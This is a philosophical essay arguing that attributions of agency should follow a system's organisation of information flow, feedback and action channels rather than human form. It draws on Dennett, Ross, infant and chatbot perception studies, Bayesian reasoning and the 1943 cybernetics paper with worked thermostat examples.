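# Attributing agency to systems that are not persons: organisation and information flow instead of human form

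## What it means to call something an agent

In the broadest sense, an agent is something that acts, rather than merely moving or having things happen to it. Philosophers apply the word primarily to adult human beings. Biologists also apply it to animals, economists to firms and households, and engineers to robots and programs. These uses overlap but differ, and much of the disagreement is about what makes something an agent. A face, a voice or a human way of moving can make a thing look like one. A rival view, which has several versions, holds that agency depends on how a system is organised to take in information, compare it with a goal and act on the result, regardless of its appearance.

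A stone rolls down a hillside and stops in a ditch. A thermostat switches a boiler on when the room gets cold and off when it is warm again. A robot moves around a surface and sets upright any bottle it finds lying on its side (an example the philosopher Philip Pettit developed with Christian List). A company raises its prices after its suppliers raise theirs. A puppet waves to children. All five move, or at least change something. Only the puppet has a face, but hardly anyone beyond early childhood would say that it waves in the same sense as the puppeteer.

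In 1978, Harry Frankfurt described the general problem as explaining the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him" (quoted in the lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*). Grammar doesn't help to draw this contrast. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who coughs, blushes or thrashes about in a seizure has in some thin sense done something, although he was passive throughout. So even a clear example of an agent makes many movements that are not its actions. Someone who falls off a wall, for instance, falls much as a stone does.

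As a working definition, an agent is a system that pursues goals by acting on information about its surroundings. This sorts most of the five cases. The stone fails because, although it ended in the ditch, it would have ended somewhere else if someone had kicked it in another direction, and nothing in it would have corrected its course. The robot qualifies because it adjusts its movements when a bottle is in a new place or has a new shape, and still stands the bottle up. As Pettit notes, it can only do this if it somehow registers the particulars of each scene. The puppet fails because the puppeteer supplies both the goal and the information. The company seems to qualify, though one may suspect that its managers do all the acting and that the company is a sort of puppet.

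A thermostat fits the wider definition of an agent, at the very bottom of the scale, but many people feel that it shouldn't. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a study of agency in organisms, gives a theoretical basis for this reluctance by treating agents as only a subset of goal-directed systems. It describes a goal-directed system as a small entity that moves within a larger field and takes its direction from that field, as a sunflower turns with the light. The sunflower may well be an agent, but some things that meet the same description clearly are not, so the study distinguishes goal-directedness from self-directedness. A thermostat would be a natural candidate for exclusion, because somebody else chooses its target temperature.

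### Agents and persons

A person is an agent that can answer for its beliefs and actions, and that others can hold responsible for them. Pettit bases his contrast between personal and non-personal agency on this ability. A dog pursues things based on what it sees and smells, but nobody can ask it to justify itself or hold it to its word. A non-person system is any candidate for agency that is not an individual person, such as an animal, a machine, a program, a company or a state. This definition leaves open whether a company, which can sign a contract and defend itself in court, might count as a person of some kind.

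Distinguishing agents from persons lets us ask four separate questions about a system: whether it is an agent, whether it is conscious, whether it is responsible for what it does, and whether it has rights. A patient in a deep coma has rights but does not act. A dog is an agent and very probably conscious, but it would be odd to hold it legally responsible for what it does. A company has legal rights and duties, though few people think it is conscious. The robot might be an agent without being conscious, responsible or a holder of rights. Daniel Dennett made this point about chess computers in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Their opponents successfully credit them with goals and information, whatever they think about the machine's material, origin, consciousness or status as a moral agent.

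Whether the robot is an agent is a separate question from whether it has rights, and answering one does not settle the other. Agency may turn out to require consciousness, but anyone who claims this has to argue for it, because it does not follow from the meaning of the word "agent".

### Parts, channels and flows

If agency depends on organisation, we need a few more terms to describe that organisation. A system's architecture is its parts, what each part does and how they connect. In an old-fashioned wall thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the air cools and closes a switch, which starts the boiler. A dial changes the temperature at which the switch closes. An action channel is a route by which a system's output changes something outside it. The thermostat's action channel is the wire to the boiler. If the wire is cut, the strip still bends as the air cools, but this has no effect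 on the room.

Feedback is an arrangement in which the effects of a system's output return as input and alter its later output. The boiler warms the air, the warm air straightens the strip, the switch opens, and the boiler stops. The puppet also has connected parts, and its waving has effects (a child laughs, another hides), but those effects return only through the puppeteer's eyes and ears. The puppet alone therefore has no feedback loop, but the puppet and puppeteer together do, so whether a system has feedback can depend on where one draws its boundary.

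An information flow is a causal dependence by which the state of one part comes to carry information about another part, or about the surroundings. How much information is something one can calculate. Suppose that a room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and that a sensor reports its condition correctly 90% of the time, whichever it is. Before the report, an observer's uncertainty about the room amounts to 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. After the report, what remains is

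−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the report carries about 0.53 bits. (It is perhaps surprising that a sensor that is right nine times out of ten conveys only about half of what a perfect one would.) A sensor that is right half the time carries nothing at all. One that is always wrong carries the full bit, because an observer who knows its habit need only reverse the report.

The calculation measures how closely two things go together, whatever the reason, so the definition also needs its causal half. If two of these sensors hang in the same room and their errors are independent, they will agree 82% of the time, and the reading of one will carry about 0.32 bits about the reading of the other. Yet nothing flows between them. They agree because the room affects them both, and warming one by hand does not change the other's reading. Information flows from one thing to another only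 if changing the first makes a difference to the second.

A flow of information is also not enough for agency. A puppet's strings accurately transmit the movements of the puppeteer's fingers, but the puppet is not an agent. The dents in a stone carry information about the rocks it has struck, but the stone doesn't use them to get anywhere in particular.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's 1971 paper also set out three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. Someone taking the physical stance uses the system's physical constitution and the laws of nature, which are enough to predict how a rock will slide down a slope, an example from the online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. Someone taking the design stance ignores the constitution and assumes that the system will work as designed. As Dennett (1981) remarks in *True Believers*, almost anyone can tell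 when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but a person who has pumped the clock full of liquid helium needs the physical stance. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them rationally. A chess computer's opponent cannot trace the currents inside it, and Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. But the opponent can work out the best move from the rules and the position, and expect the computer to make it. The same person can later take the design stance to improve the program and the physical stance to repair the machine, without inconsistency.

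Something can be an agent without having a human form. Dennett imagines a planet whose inhabitants could be arbitrarily different from humans. If they evolved by natural selection, a visitor could find out what they need and what they can detect, use this to ascribe beliefs and desires to them, and start predicting their behaviour. Dennett concedes that this is a sort of anthropomorphising, but calls it "conceptually innocent" because the visitor applies only the categories of rationality, perception and action, not particular human tastes or feelings.

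The intentional stance may seem too easy to apply. By 1981 Dennett was applying it to clams, to a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it "comes to believe" the room is warm enough, and even to lightning, which according to his electrician always wants to find the best way to ground. By the same reasoning, one might say that a stone wants to reach the valley. Dennett's 1971 paper offers a partial answer, which is that the stance can be expected to be useful when there is reason to assume good design and when prediction from the physical and design stances is impractical. Neither condition holds for the stone.

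*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by Jonathan Bennett, spells out how one can say that a thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65 and thought that closing the switch was the way to raise it. Bennett compares this with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiologist is unlikely to find anything that all these episodes share and that the animal's other behaviour lacks, but in all of them the animal was after food. The thermostat does one thing by one mechanism, so once somebody has described the strip and the switch, saying what it wants adds very little. This seems a good reason to treat the thermostat as a borderline case of agency, whether agency belongs to the system itself or is attributed to it by the person predicting its behaviour.

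### People first or insects first

Dennett's examples range from clams to chess machines, but philosophers have more often started with an adult acting on purpose. Don Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, finds a fairly constant idea from Aristotle through Kant that the prototypical agent is the goal-pursuing aspect of a single person, from the time mature practical reasoning begins until it ends. In Donald Davidson's version, intention is the mark of an action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from intentional human action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. Insects and robots are then described mainly by what they lack compared with people.

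Frankfurt replied to this way of thinking with the example of a spider. A spider that walks across a table controls the movements of its legs, but if someone picks it up and moves its legs for it, the legs merely move. Frankfurt held that this contrast and the corresponding one in people "are the same", in words quoted in the teaching slides *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders*. If he is right, and if spiders have no intentions, then intention cannot be what distinguishes action from mere movement in people either. A follower of Davidson can deny that the contrasts are the same, or can question whether anybody is sure that spiders lack intentions, as *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* does with reference to research on spider cognition. The second reply preserves the wording of Davidson's view, but it requires a much thinner idea of intention than the one philosophers started with.

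In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), Ross goes further than Frankfurt, arguing that simple goal-directed systems governed by feedback, such as insects, should be the prototypes of agency, and that people should count as agents "by extension", in the same sense as countries or corporations. Ross explains why in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves* (2006), drawing on economics, where an agent is anything whose behaviour fits a small set of consistency axioms. One of these is transitivity, which requires that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefer x to z. An insect fits such a model fairly well throughout its life, so each insect counts as a single agent.

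A human being doesn't fit this description. One finding Ross reviews is that people reverse their preferences over time because they discount the future hyperbolically. In a common form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A at a delay of D days has a present value of A/(1 + kD). If k = 0.2, £110 in 31 days is worth more than £100 in 30 days (15.3 against 14.3), so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the choice is between £100 now, valued at 100, and £110 tomorrow, valued at 91.7, so the same person takes the £100. Someone who discounted exponentially, by a fixed proportion for each day of delay, would never switch in this way.

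Ross concludes that a human organism embodies any particular economic agent only episodically, which makes it more like a country than like a bug. When a country's trade policy becomes inconsistent, economists break the country up into lobbies and politicians with their own aims, and Ross would have them model a person, for many purposes, as a bargaining community too. He does not think an agent needs a brain. He calls starfish, which have none, "perfectly respectable agents". A large firm can also respond profitably to a change in costs even though no one in it has worked out the response.

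Ross says explicitly that the economic agent is a theoretical construction, shaped for modelling markets. That insects fit it neatly is a reason to begin modelling with insects, but it hardly shows that the person who took the £100 had ceased to be an agent in the ordinary sense, or had become a different one overnight. Ross responds by asking what could show that a system is pursuing its goals if they contradict one another across the board. That is a fair question about wholesale contradiction, but it has much less force against ordinary weakness of will, and Ross himself allows that utility theory can handle limited, local contradictions.

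The older tradition was also concerned with personal agency, which involves giving reasons and answering for one's conduct, and no insect does that. One can consistently take the insect as the model of an agent and the adult human being as the model of a person. The choice of model for agency still affects how we judge a company. If the model is an individual person, a company is an agent only in a loose sense, and its internal quarrels and changes of course count against its being one. They count no more against the company than against the people who work there if the model is an insect.

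## The argument against judging agency by appearance

An insect and a company look nothing alike, and neither looks like a person. If both can be agents, something other than their looks must make them so. The argument for this has four steps:

1. To call something an agent is to claim that it will pursue a goal across changed circumstances.
2. Human form (a face, a human-like body, voice or way of moving) is neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing a goal in this way.
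3. What produces such goal pursuit is the organisation of information flows, feedback and action channels.
4. So attributions of agency should follow organisation and not human form.

Premise 1 describes what a speaker commits to by using the word. Anyone who says that a dog is after a ball expects it to go round the sofa when the ball rolls behind it. But a dog stops pursuing the ball when it falls asleep, and it can't get through a steel door. "Changed circumstances" must therefore mean a reasonable range of circumstances, and people will disagree about where that range ends. Someone who believes that agents must also be alive or conscious can accept the premise, but will take the argument to show only part of what agency requires.

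Premise 2 is the easiest to support. It needs only one example of something that has a human form but pursues no goal, and one of something that pursues a goal but has no human form. Premise 3 is much harder to support because it is a causal claim. It needs an account of how feedback and the rest produce goal pursuit, and evidence that rewiring a system changes what it can pursue while repainting it doesn't.

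Step 4 follows only if we should attribute a property on the basis of whatever makes the attribution true. Hardly anybody will object to that, but the step is easy to misread as advice about where to look. We can still judge from outside, often at a glance, as we do when we decide that a dog wants the ball without inspecting its nervous system. We can even count a face as evidence, if faces turn out to be good evidence, but we can't treat the face as what makes the judgement correct.

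### Faces without agents, agents without faces

A human appearance is not enough to make something an agent. A wax figure has the face, hands and posture of a particular person but does not respond to what happens around it. A film of a man running for a train also reproduces his movement and voice, but the image on the screen is not an agent, because it will run in the same way whatever happens in the cinema. A living human body is not enough either, because a patient in a deep coma has one and pursues no goals.

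The other half of the premise needs a more carefully chosen example. Pettit's bottle-righting robot is suitable because premise 1 is about what the robot does, which we can check without opening it up. The robot copes with changes to the bottle, and it has no face. It would be circular to say that it is an agent because it has the right organisation, since that is what the argument is meant to establish. Readers who doubt machine examples can use one of Ross's starfish instead.

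For more than eighty years, psychologists have studied how people recognise agents. Their results don't fit very well with the view that we recognise agents by their human form and are mostly right when we do. That view is more tempting than the idea that a face makes something an agent, which few people believe.

### What makes people see agency

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the 34 women in the first group to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living beings, usually people (two chose birds), and 19 told a connected story, often about two men fighting over a girl. The other woman described the film almost entirely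 in geometric terms, but called the large triangle "he" towards the end.

Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to interpret the shapes as persons, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, a bully or something similar. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards and answered some of the same questions, and their stories varied much more. These two groups are weaker evidence that people see agents unprompted, because they were given instructions or questions that already mentioned persons. Even in the first group, some of the women may have used words like "fight" and "chase" for convenience, as Heider and Simmel do when they summarise the film, because a purely geometrical description would be too complicated. Still, nearly everyone wrote about the shapes as agents, although they had no faces or limbs and were pieces of cardboard that someone had pushed a short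 distance between exposures.

The film shows that movement can replace a face as a cue to agency. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow*, varied face and behaviour separately. They sat twelve-month-old infants opposite either an adult stranger or a furry brown object the size of a dog, with or without eyes, nose and ears. In some conditions the object beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed a light when the infant moved. In others it beeped and flashed just as much, but on a schedule taken from another infant's session, so its activity did not depend on what this infant did. After a minute the person or object turned 45 degrees to one side. The score was the number of looks the infant made to that side minus the number to the other.

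| What the infant faced | Infants | Mean score | Infants who looked more to the side of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult stranger who responded | 15 | 1.62 | 10 |
| Object with a face that responded | 13 | 1.54 | 10 |
| Object without a face that responded | 20 | 1.35 | 14 |
| Object with a face that did not respond | 13 | 1.18 | 8 |
| Object with neither | 19 | −0.46 | 6 |

Johnson and colleagues tested 83 infants and excluded three from the analysis. Either a face or responsiveness was enough to make infants follow the turn. Having both had no further effect, and infants followed a real person no more than the furry object with both. The researchers concede that this doesn't settle what infants have in mind when they follow a gaze. But the infants' response can't be a reflex to anything that turns, because the object with neither feature turned in the same way without having this effect.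 In an earlier experiment by Johnson, adults who watched the same object explained its turning in mental terms ("Maybe it wanted me to talk to it") when it had a face, was responsive, or both, but never when it had neither.

The responsive object was a sort of puppet. Its light and beeper worked by remote control, and experimenters behind a curtain turned it with a hidden handle. In a sense, then, the infants who followed it correctly detected an agent and were mistaken only about its location. The infants who followed the unresponsive object with a face had less reason to think an agent was involved.

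Following something's gaze is less than attributing a goal to it. To test whether infants attribute goals, the psychologist Amanda Woodward let them watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. An infant who thought the hand was after the first toy should look longer when it reaches to the same place as before and grasps the other toy. Shimizu and Johnson (2004) extended this research to an unfamiliar non-human object. A follow-up, *Actors and actions* (2007), by Johnson, Shimizu and Ok, reports that twelve-month-olds attribute goals to unfamiliar non-human agents, in this case a faceless green blob, as well as to people. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration, not motion onset* lists Shimizu and Johnson's experiment among several that together indicate that simple self-started motion is neither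 sufficient nor necessary for infants to see a goal-directed agent.

Other results support a role for appearance. Guajardo and Woodward (2004), in *Is agency skin-deep*, found that infants of seven and twelve months kept track of what a bare hand was reaching for, but that neither age group did so when the hand wore a glove, which changed only how the reach looked. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* reviews an experiment in which infants of six and a half months were surprised when a person or a robot with a human-like face took a needless detour, but not when a plain block did. A later experiment by Gergely Csibra, modelled closely on this one, suggests that infants of that age do not need the face. Infants therefore use a human surface as one of several cues, rather than relying on organisation alone.

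### Seeing agency and being right about it

None of these experiments shows which attributions are correct. Heider and Simmel said they were studying how a response depends on what people are shown, not whether the response is right. Almost everyone saw the cardboard triangles as agents, though they weren't, and the infants failed to recognise that the gloved hand belonged to one. Responsiveness can mislead too. According to *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, John Watson found that two-month-olds who could move a toy above their crib by moving their heads began to coo and smile at it.

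People may err in this direction because a readiness to see agents everywhere serves them well, even though most of the doubtful cases turn out not to be agents. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* gives the example of a green tube in the grass, which might be a snake or a hose. If overlooking a snake is a hundred times as bad as running away from a hose, it is better to jump back whenever the chance of a snake is above about 1%. A gardener who thinks there is a 2% chance that the tube is a snake is right to jump back, but should still believe that it is a hose.

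The philosopher Helen Steward argues in *Animal Agency* that what an agent is isn't merely a matter of choosing a definition, and cites evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire a basic concept of agency very early. If the concept is a natural one, the cues that prompt us to apply it may partly determine what it means. Even if they do, an infant in Woodward's test who has decided that the hand is after a toy expects it to reach for the same toy in its new place. This is a simple case of premise 1, and the expectation can turn out to be wrong. So even a one-year-old's concept of an agent seems to leave room for mistakes about what is one.

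Chatbots provide a recent and fairly clean test of appearance, since their makers can add human touches without changing the underlying system. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) finds that the literature distinguishes such cues (names, avatars, emojis, a style of speech) from the attributions they may prompt. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the cues for 2,400 participants in six countries, all of whom knew they were chatting with a machine. The most humanlike version had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally at a varying speed, and behaved warmly. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Participants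 rated the first version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but their ratings of its intelligence, competence and consciousness didn't change significantly, and neither did the number of points they entrusted to it in a game.

The effect on the humanlike rating was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although with about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The questionnaire had no item on agency, so the results are only indirectly relevant to the argument. They are still useful because one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced the text in every version. The rating changed with the instructions and presentation, so participants can't have been rating the model's architecture.

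The users' judgements also depended heavily on how researchers asked for them. In a first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 1,100 people in ten countries, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire gave them a scale for it, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked to say in their own words what had made it seem human or not. Far more mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%) or the speed of the replies (23%). Some of the variation may come from differences between users. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom* (2026), nine of thirteen user characteristics raised the tendency to treat an assistant as having a mind, while the assistant's style made no difference. The users were simulated, so this is at most a hypothesis about people.

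### What a face is worth as evidence

A cue can be fallible and still be useful, so it helps to put numbers on the comparison. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that an unfamiliar thing has a 20% chance of being an agent, and that 60% of agents have a face, as do 40% of non-agents. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the odds by the ratio of these two frequencies. The odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the thing turns out to have a face, they rise to

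0.25 × (0.6/0.4) = 0.375,

which is a probability of about 27%.

Now forget the face, go back to 20%, and disturb the thing while it seems to be pursuing something. Suppose that an agent recovers from such a disturbance 90% of the time and a non-agent 20% of the time. One recovery multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises the probability to about 53%. Three independent recoveries give

0.25 × 4.5³ ≈ 22.8,

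or about 96%. Adding the face to these would only take it to 97%.

"Independent" here means that agents that have recovered once are no more likely than other agents to recover again, and likewise for non-agents. This is hard to believe when the same test is repeated. A toy with a weight in its base stands up after the first push because of the weight, and it will stand up after the second and third for the same reason. If the 20% of non-agents that pass are all like this toy and pass every time, then the chance that a non-agent passes three identical tests is still 20%, not the 0.8% that the calculation assumed. If the agents that pass once also pass every time, the second and third pushes add no evidence, and the probability stays at 53%. It is much better to disturb the thing in ways that a single trick can't handle, for instance by moving the goal, then blocking the usual route, then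 changing the surface it moves on. Even then, one flexible trick might work against two of the three, so 96% is the most that these figures allow.

This result depends heavily on the numbers chosen, and a defender of faces could choose others. If only 1% of non-agents had a face, finding one would raise the probability of agency from 20% to about 94%, nearly as much as the three recoveries. This may have been closer to the truth for most of human history, when the only things with human faces, apart from statues, masks and dolls, were people. The value of a face as evidence depends on how common faces are among the non-agents nearby. It falls as manufacturers put faces and names on more things, even if those things are otherwise unchanged. This supports the argument, but it doesn't show that people were ever foolish to go by faces.

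### The body as channel and the body as shape

Someone who thinks that agency is essentially embodied will object that appearance cannot be irrelevant if bodies matter to agency. On this view, real goal pursuit depends on legs, skin, weight and reach, and not just on an organisation that could be realised in anything. Pettit's robot could not act on its goal without wheels, a gripper, levers and something to scan the table with. The body may even do work that we would otherwise credit to a controller. Tad McGeer's walking machines of around 1990 had no motor or sensors, yet they walked down a gentle slope because of the way their legs swung.

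"Body" can mean a set of sensors and action channels, including the mechanics that turn an output into an effect, or it can mean a human shape. The embodiment theorist has shown that the first matters, and premise 3 already includes action channels, although diagrams of agents do tend to leave out the mechanics. The defender of human form needs to show that the second matters. We can usually vary one without the other. If we replace the robot's gripper with a suction cup that can lift the same bottles, the robot looks different but pursues the same goal. If we instead give it realistic hands and cut the wires to them, it looks more human but no longer pursues any goal. McGeer's machines also had no identifiable goal, although they walked with a rather human gait.

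The human shape is a useful channel in some settings. We build stairs, door handles and scissors for human legs and hands, so a robot with legs and hands will get further in an ordinary house than one on wheels. A face can also be a channel, since it changes what other people do. The infants in Johnson's study turned their heads because a furry object had eyes. In both cases, the shape matters because of what the system can do with it in a particular environment, and a robot on wheels would do better in a warehouse with flat floors. If nothing controls a face, the system that has it can't use it to act on people, even if they turn to look.

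A stronger version of the reply is that an agent's body must be alive, in the sense that it keeps itself going. This would exclude the robot because it isn't alive, regardless of how it looks. A starfish would meet this requirement, as would many other living things without a face.

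## Feedback and goal-directed behaviour

Premise 3 of the argument, that organisation is what produces goal pursuit, needs an account of how. The best-known is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which classifies behaviour in both animals and machines and argues that goal pursuit in the strict sense is behaviour that corrects its own errors. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to work out where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there. Self-correcting machines were much older. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a description from 1624 of a furnace by Cornelis Drebbel that would keep its fire at any desired heat.

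### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, and divide it into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the bird only steers energy that stays outside it. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. Feedback behaviour can also be predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. Hitting a moving target with a stone requires second-order prediction, because the thrower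 must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

A machine can be made for a purpose without being purposeful. A clock has a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun also has a purpose, but someone can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because reaching a goal is part of how it works.

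The feedback is negative, which means that the margin of error, the distance between the thing and its goal, controls what it does next, and the correction reduces the error. (Positive feedback, as in some electrical amplifiers, adds to the input and corrects nothing.) The paper is not quite consistent about which behaviour needs negative feedback. It suggests that all purposeful behaviour does, but it also describes a class of purposeful behaviour without any, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. The paper probably means that the snake needs a signal from the frog to aim, but gets none after the strike begins. Strictly, then, only the kind of purposeful behaviour that Rosenblueth and colleagues call teleological involves negative feedback.

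In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow only partly support the view that agency depends on organisation. They agree that looks and material don't matter, and they classify the behaviour of organisms made of protein and machines made of metal in the same way. But they deliberately ignore internal structure and study only how output relates to input, which is probably not enough to identify goal-directed behaviour. A torpedo on a preset course may hit a ship that happens to be in its path, and on that run it will look just like a homing torpedo. To tell the two apart, we have to open the torpedo, or move the ship and see whether the torpedo follows.

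### Once round the loop

A room's heating controller reads the temperature (sense), subtracts it from the target of 20 °C (compare) and sets the heating according to the difference (act). The heating changes the temperature, and the controller repeats these steps with the new reading.

Let T be the temperature of the room, O the temperature outside, and u the rate at which the heating warms the room, in degrees an hour. Suppose that the room loses 0.1 °C an hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the outside. Then

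change in T per hour = u − 0.1 (T − O),

and the room settles where heating and loss balance, at T = O + 10u.

Without the feedback loop, the heating runs at a constant u = 1.5, and the room settles at 15 °C above the outside temperature. It settles at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, and at 10 °C when the outside temperature falls to −5 °C.

Now let the controller add 0.9 °C an hour for each degree below 20:

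u = 1.5 + 0.9 (20 − T).

The room settles where 0.1 (T − O) = 1.5 + 0.9 (20 − T), which works out as

T = 19.5 + 0.1 O.

When it is 5 °C outside, the room again settles at 20 °C. At −5 °C outside, it settles at 19 °C, where the heating supplies 2.4 °C an hour and the room loses the same amount (0.1 × 24). The same cold spell cooled the first room by ten degrees, compared with one degree here.

As long as it stays at 5 °C outside, both rooms stay at 20 °C, and one might credit both heaters with the goal of keeping them there. Only the change in the weather shows that one heater was pursuing 20 °C while the other merely produced it. We would expect this from premise 1, which ties agency to what happens when circumstances change.

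The controlled room does not get back to 20 °C, though, because the missing degree keeps the extra heating on. If the room reached 20 °C, the extra heating would stop and the room would cool again. A stronger response of 1.9 °C an hour per degree would halve the shortfall, and a controller that kept raising the heating for as long as any error remained could remove it. Even without these improvements, the 20 °C target explains what the heating does, so a system can pursue a goal that it never quite reaches.

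### Acting on the cause instead of the error

A feed-forward controller can cope with cold weather without feedback. It measures the disturbance and cancels it in advance, without checking the result. With a thermometer outside the house and none inside, it could set the heating to u = 0.1 (20 − O), which is exactly what the room needs. The last column of the table shows the settled temperatures when an open window also doubles the rate of heat loss.

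| Heating | 5 °C outside | −5 °C outside | −5 °C outside, window open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20 °C | 10 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Feed-forward | 20 °C | 20 °C | 7.5 °C |
| Feedback | 20 °C | 19 °C | 16.8 °C |

Feed-forward control does better than feedback in the second column but much worse in the third, where its formula still uses the old rate of heat loss because it receives no information about the change. The feedback controller has no information about windows or weather, but it doesn't need any, because whatever cools the room changes the temperature it measures. Whether it would also change its own rule if someone fitted a different heater is a separate question. The striking snake relies on something like feed-forward control, and so would a machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine, which is set to run into a lamp although it is insensitive to light. Such systems can be said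 to act on information about a goal at the start, but they pursue it only as long as the assumptions built into them hold.

Feedback can make deviations grow if the corrections come too late. Suppose that our controller follows the same rule as before but reads the thermometer only every three hours and leaves the heating unchanged in between. When the outside temperature falls to −5 °C, the readings go from 20 °C to 17.4, then 21.5, then 15.0. Each reading is about 1.6 times as far from 19 °C, where the room would otherwise settle, as the one before, and on the opposite side. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots more and more in this way, and compare it with patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient is steady at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, their hand swings more and more widely as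 it nears the mouth. Goal pursuit therefore requires more than the right parts and connections, and premise 3 must take organisation to include the strength and timing of the flows.

### Does the definition fit everything?

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definitions far too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a static object would count as behaving if other things moved around it. The 1943 paper also did not define "correlation", and in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, which any two things do. For example, a stone that rolls into a ditch has reached a definite relation to the ditch.

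The static object and the stone pose little difficulty, because neither supplies the energy for an output and the first division therefore excludes both. The room with constant heating is a harder case. If someone warms it from 10 °C to 15 °C with a fan heater and then leaves, it loses heat faster than before and drifts back to 10 °C. Taylor describes negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on it indirectly to oppose what it is doing. By that description the room has negative feedback, and 10 °C looks like its goal. The equations don't exclude this reading, because both rooms return to their settled temperature after a disturbance. They differ only in the strength of the correction, which is 0.1 °C an hour for each degree of error in one room and 1.0 °C in the other.

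The rooms differ in the causal route back to their steady temperature. In the controlled room, nine tenths of the correction runs through a thermometer, a comparison with 20 and a boiler. If someone cuts the wire between the thermometer and the boiler, the 1.0 drops to 0.1. The other room has no such wire, and its supposed goal changes degree for degree with the outdoor temperature. This seems to me an adequate answer to Taylor, but it relies on causal connections inside the system, which the 1943 method left out.

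Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor had objected to nearly everything in the earlier paper. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if the car had mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a human driver.

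It makes hardly any difference to the man. Either car turns left when he jumps left, so he should treat both as chasing him. The example also suggests how to pick out one correlation from the many that Taylor's objection allows. The car is getting closer to a lamp-post too, but it would not change course if we moved the lamp-post. One can still object that the human driver's desire to kill the man and belief that he is ahead are what make the chase purposeful. That may be right about murder, for which we hold persons responsible, but for agency in the wider sense it assumes what is in dispute, that a purpose has to be a state of a mind like ours.

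### Missing goals and borrowed goals

Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty in 1959, about goals that do not exist. A cat will wait at a hole long after the mouse has died, and people have searched for the fountain of youth. On the 1943 definition, a goal is a relation to another object and feedback consists of signals from that object, so nothing can pursue an object that isn't there. No signals came from the mouse or the fountain, so the definition leaves it unclear what the cat and the people were pursuing.

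The heating example suggests how a system can have a goal that does not exist. While the controller works on a cold night, there is no 20 °C room to send it signals. It compares signals from the actual room with a number in its own rule. If we locate the goal in that internal standard, nothing outside the system has to correspond to it. But the goal then becomes harder to infer from behaviour. A torpedo that steers by engine noise will chase a decoy with a loudspeaker. We can say that it is pursuing a ship and has made a mistake, or that it is pursuing noise and has made none, and the feedback loop is the same either way. The 1943 account cannot settle which description is right without an account of what a system's inner states are about.

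Another objection is that the goal of 20 degrees belongs to whoever set the thermostat. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, treats the 1943 paper as a leading example of the "artifact model" of purpose, which holds that the similarity between organisms and designed machines is enough to explain what purposes are. He draws on earlier critics of cybernetics, who held that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. On this view, a torpedo has a purpose only because its makers had one, and feedback cannot explain agency because talk of a machine's goals presupposes an agent.

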